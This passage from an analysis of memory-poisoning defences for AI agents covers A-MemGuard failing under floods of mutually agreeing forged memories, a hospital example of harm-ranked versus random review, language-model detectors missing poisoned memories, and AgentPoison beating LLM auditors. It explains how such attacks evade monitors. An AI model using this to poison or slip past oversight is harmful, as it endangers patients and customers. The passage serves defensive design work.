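Like the voting systems for knowledge bases, A-MemGuard needs honest records to outnumber the planted ones, and it may reject an honest correction. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the memory with forged entries that agree with each other, because the honest memories then look like outliers.

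Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks show up in metadata even when the text looks normal. A hundred notes that agree with each other deserve less trust if they all came from one new account.

### Ten thousand writes and 200 checks

Suppose a hospital's agents make 10,000 writes a day, 20 of them malicious, and its staff can check 200 writes a day. At ten minutes each, those checks take more than four people working full time.

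If staff choose the 200 at random, they read 2% of the writes. They will come across a malicious one about every two and a half days, and roughly 50 other malicious writes will go unread in that time.

They could instead sort the writes by the harm each could do. A program can do this using simple facts, such as which record the write changes, who else will see it and which actions it could affect. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that attackers mostly aim for serious harm.

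| What the write could affect | Writes a day | Malicious | Read at random | Read in order of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dose, a payment or a permission | 150 | 12 | 3 | 150 |
| The same user's later tasks | 850 | 6 | 17 | 50 |
| Only the current task | 9,000 | 2 | 180 | 0 |

With ranked review, reviewers see about 12 of the 20 malicious writes each day, compared with 0.4 under random sampling. If they recognise 80% of the malicious writes they read, they stop about ten a day.

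The advantage of ranked review depends on where the malicious writes are. If they were spread evenly over all 10,000, both methods would find 0.4 a day, but ranked review would find the ones that could do the most damage. To test whether the sorting rules miss malicious writes, the hospital should also use perhaps 20 of its 200 daily checks on random writes from the bottom group. Over a month that makes 600 checks, enough for a 95% chance of including at least one malicious write if one in 200 in that group is malicious.

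Sorting by how suspicious a write looks is less reliable. Wei and colleagues cite a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memories. False alarms are also a problem. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any risky request to their agents. On one set of health records, it caught 123 of 135 malicious requests but flagged 34 of 50 clean ones. In the hospital, that rate would mean about 6,800 clean writes flagged a day. On the other set, it flagged 3 of 50 clean requests, which would still mean about 600 clean writes flagged a day, three times what the staff can check. For the shopping agent, it raised no false alarms but missed 82 of the 135 malicious requests.

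### When writing outgrows review

The case for selective holds is that most of what an agent writes hardly matters to anyone else. In the example, only 150 of 10,000 writes have to wait, and the agents can make the rest without delay.

But the number of reviewers is limited, while an organisation can add agents very quickly. If W is the number of writes a day, h the share that needs approval and C the number of checks that staff can make, review keeps up only while

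W × h ≤ C.

With 200 checks, h can be at most 2% for 10,000 writes and 0.2% for 100,000. If the share stays at 1.5% at the higher volume, there will be 1,500 dangerous writes a day, and staff can read fewer than one in seven. The hospital then has to let dangerous writes through unread, make its agents wait in a growing queue, or define "dangerous" more narrowly. Tired reviewers may also start approving everything, which protects nobody even though the records show that the writes were reviewed.

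Using another AI model as the reviewer doesn't solve this yet. When Wei and colleagues had a language model audit the health-records agent's memories, the AgentPoison attack still succeeded 100% of the time in three of the four set-ups and 72% in the fourth. The auditors were small models from 2024, and a current model might do better.

Permissions scale much better than reviewing notes because they limit what the agent can do, regardless of what its notes contain. If the software lets an agent send invoices only to addresses on an approved list, a false preference in its notes can't make it send them elsewhere, even if nobody finds the note. Ten times as many notes would require no more reviewers unless more people asked for new permissions. However, a tightly restricted agent is less useful, and permissions don't protect against bad advice, such as a recommendation for the company behind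 a summary button.

Rollback can remove a bad note and its copies if the system has recorded which notes came from which, but it can't recall an invoice the agent has already sent. Permissions therefore have to cover actions that nobody can undo, while rollback can deal with most of the harmless-looking notes that staff never read.

Even then, someone has to review additions to the approved list. An agent could propose a new invoice address at any time, but the address would stay off the list until an accountant had phoned the customer. There might be only a few such requests a day, even if the agents write many notes.
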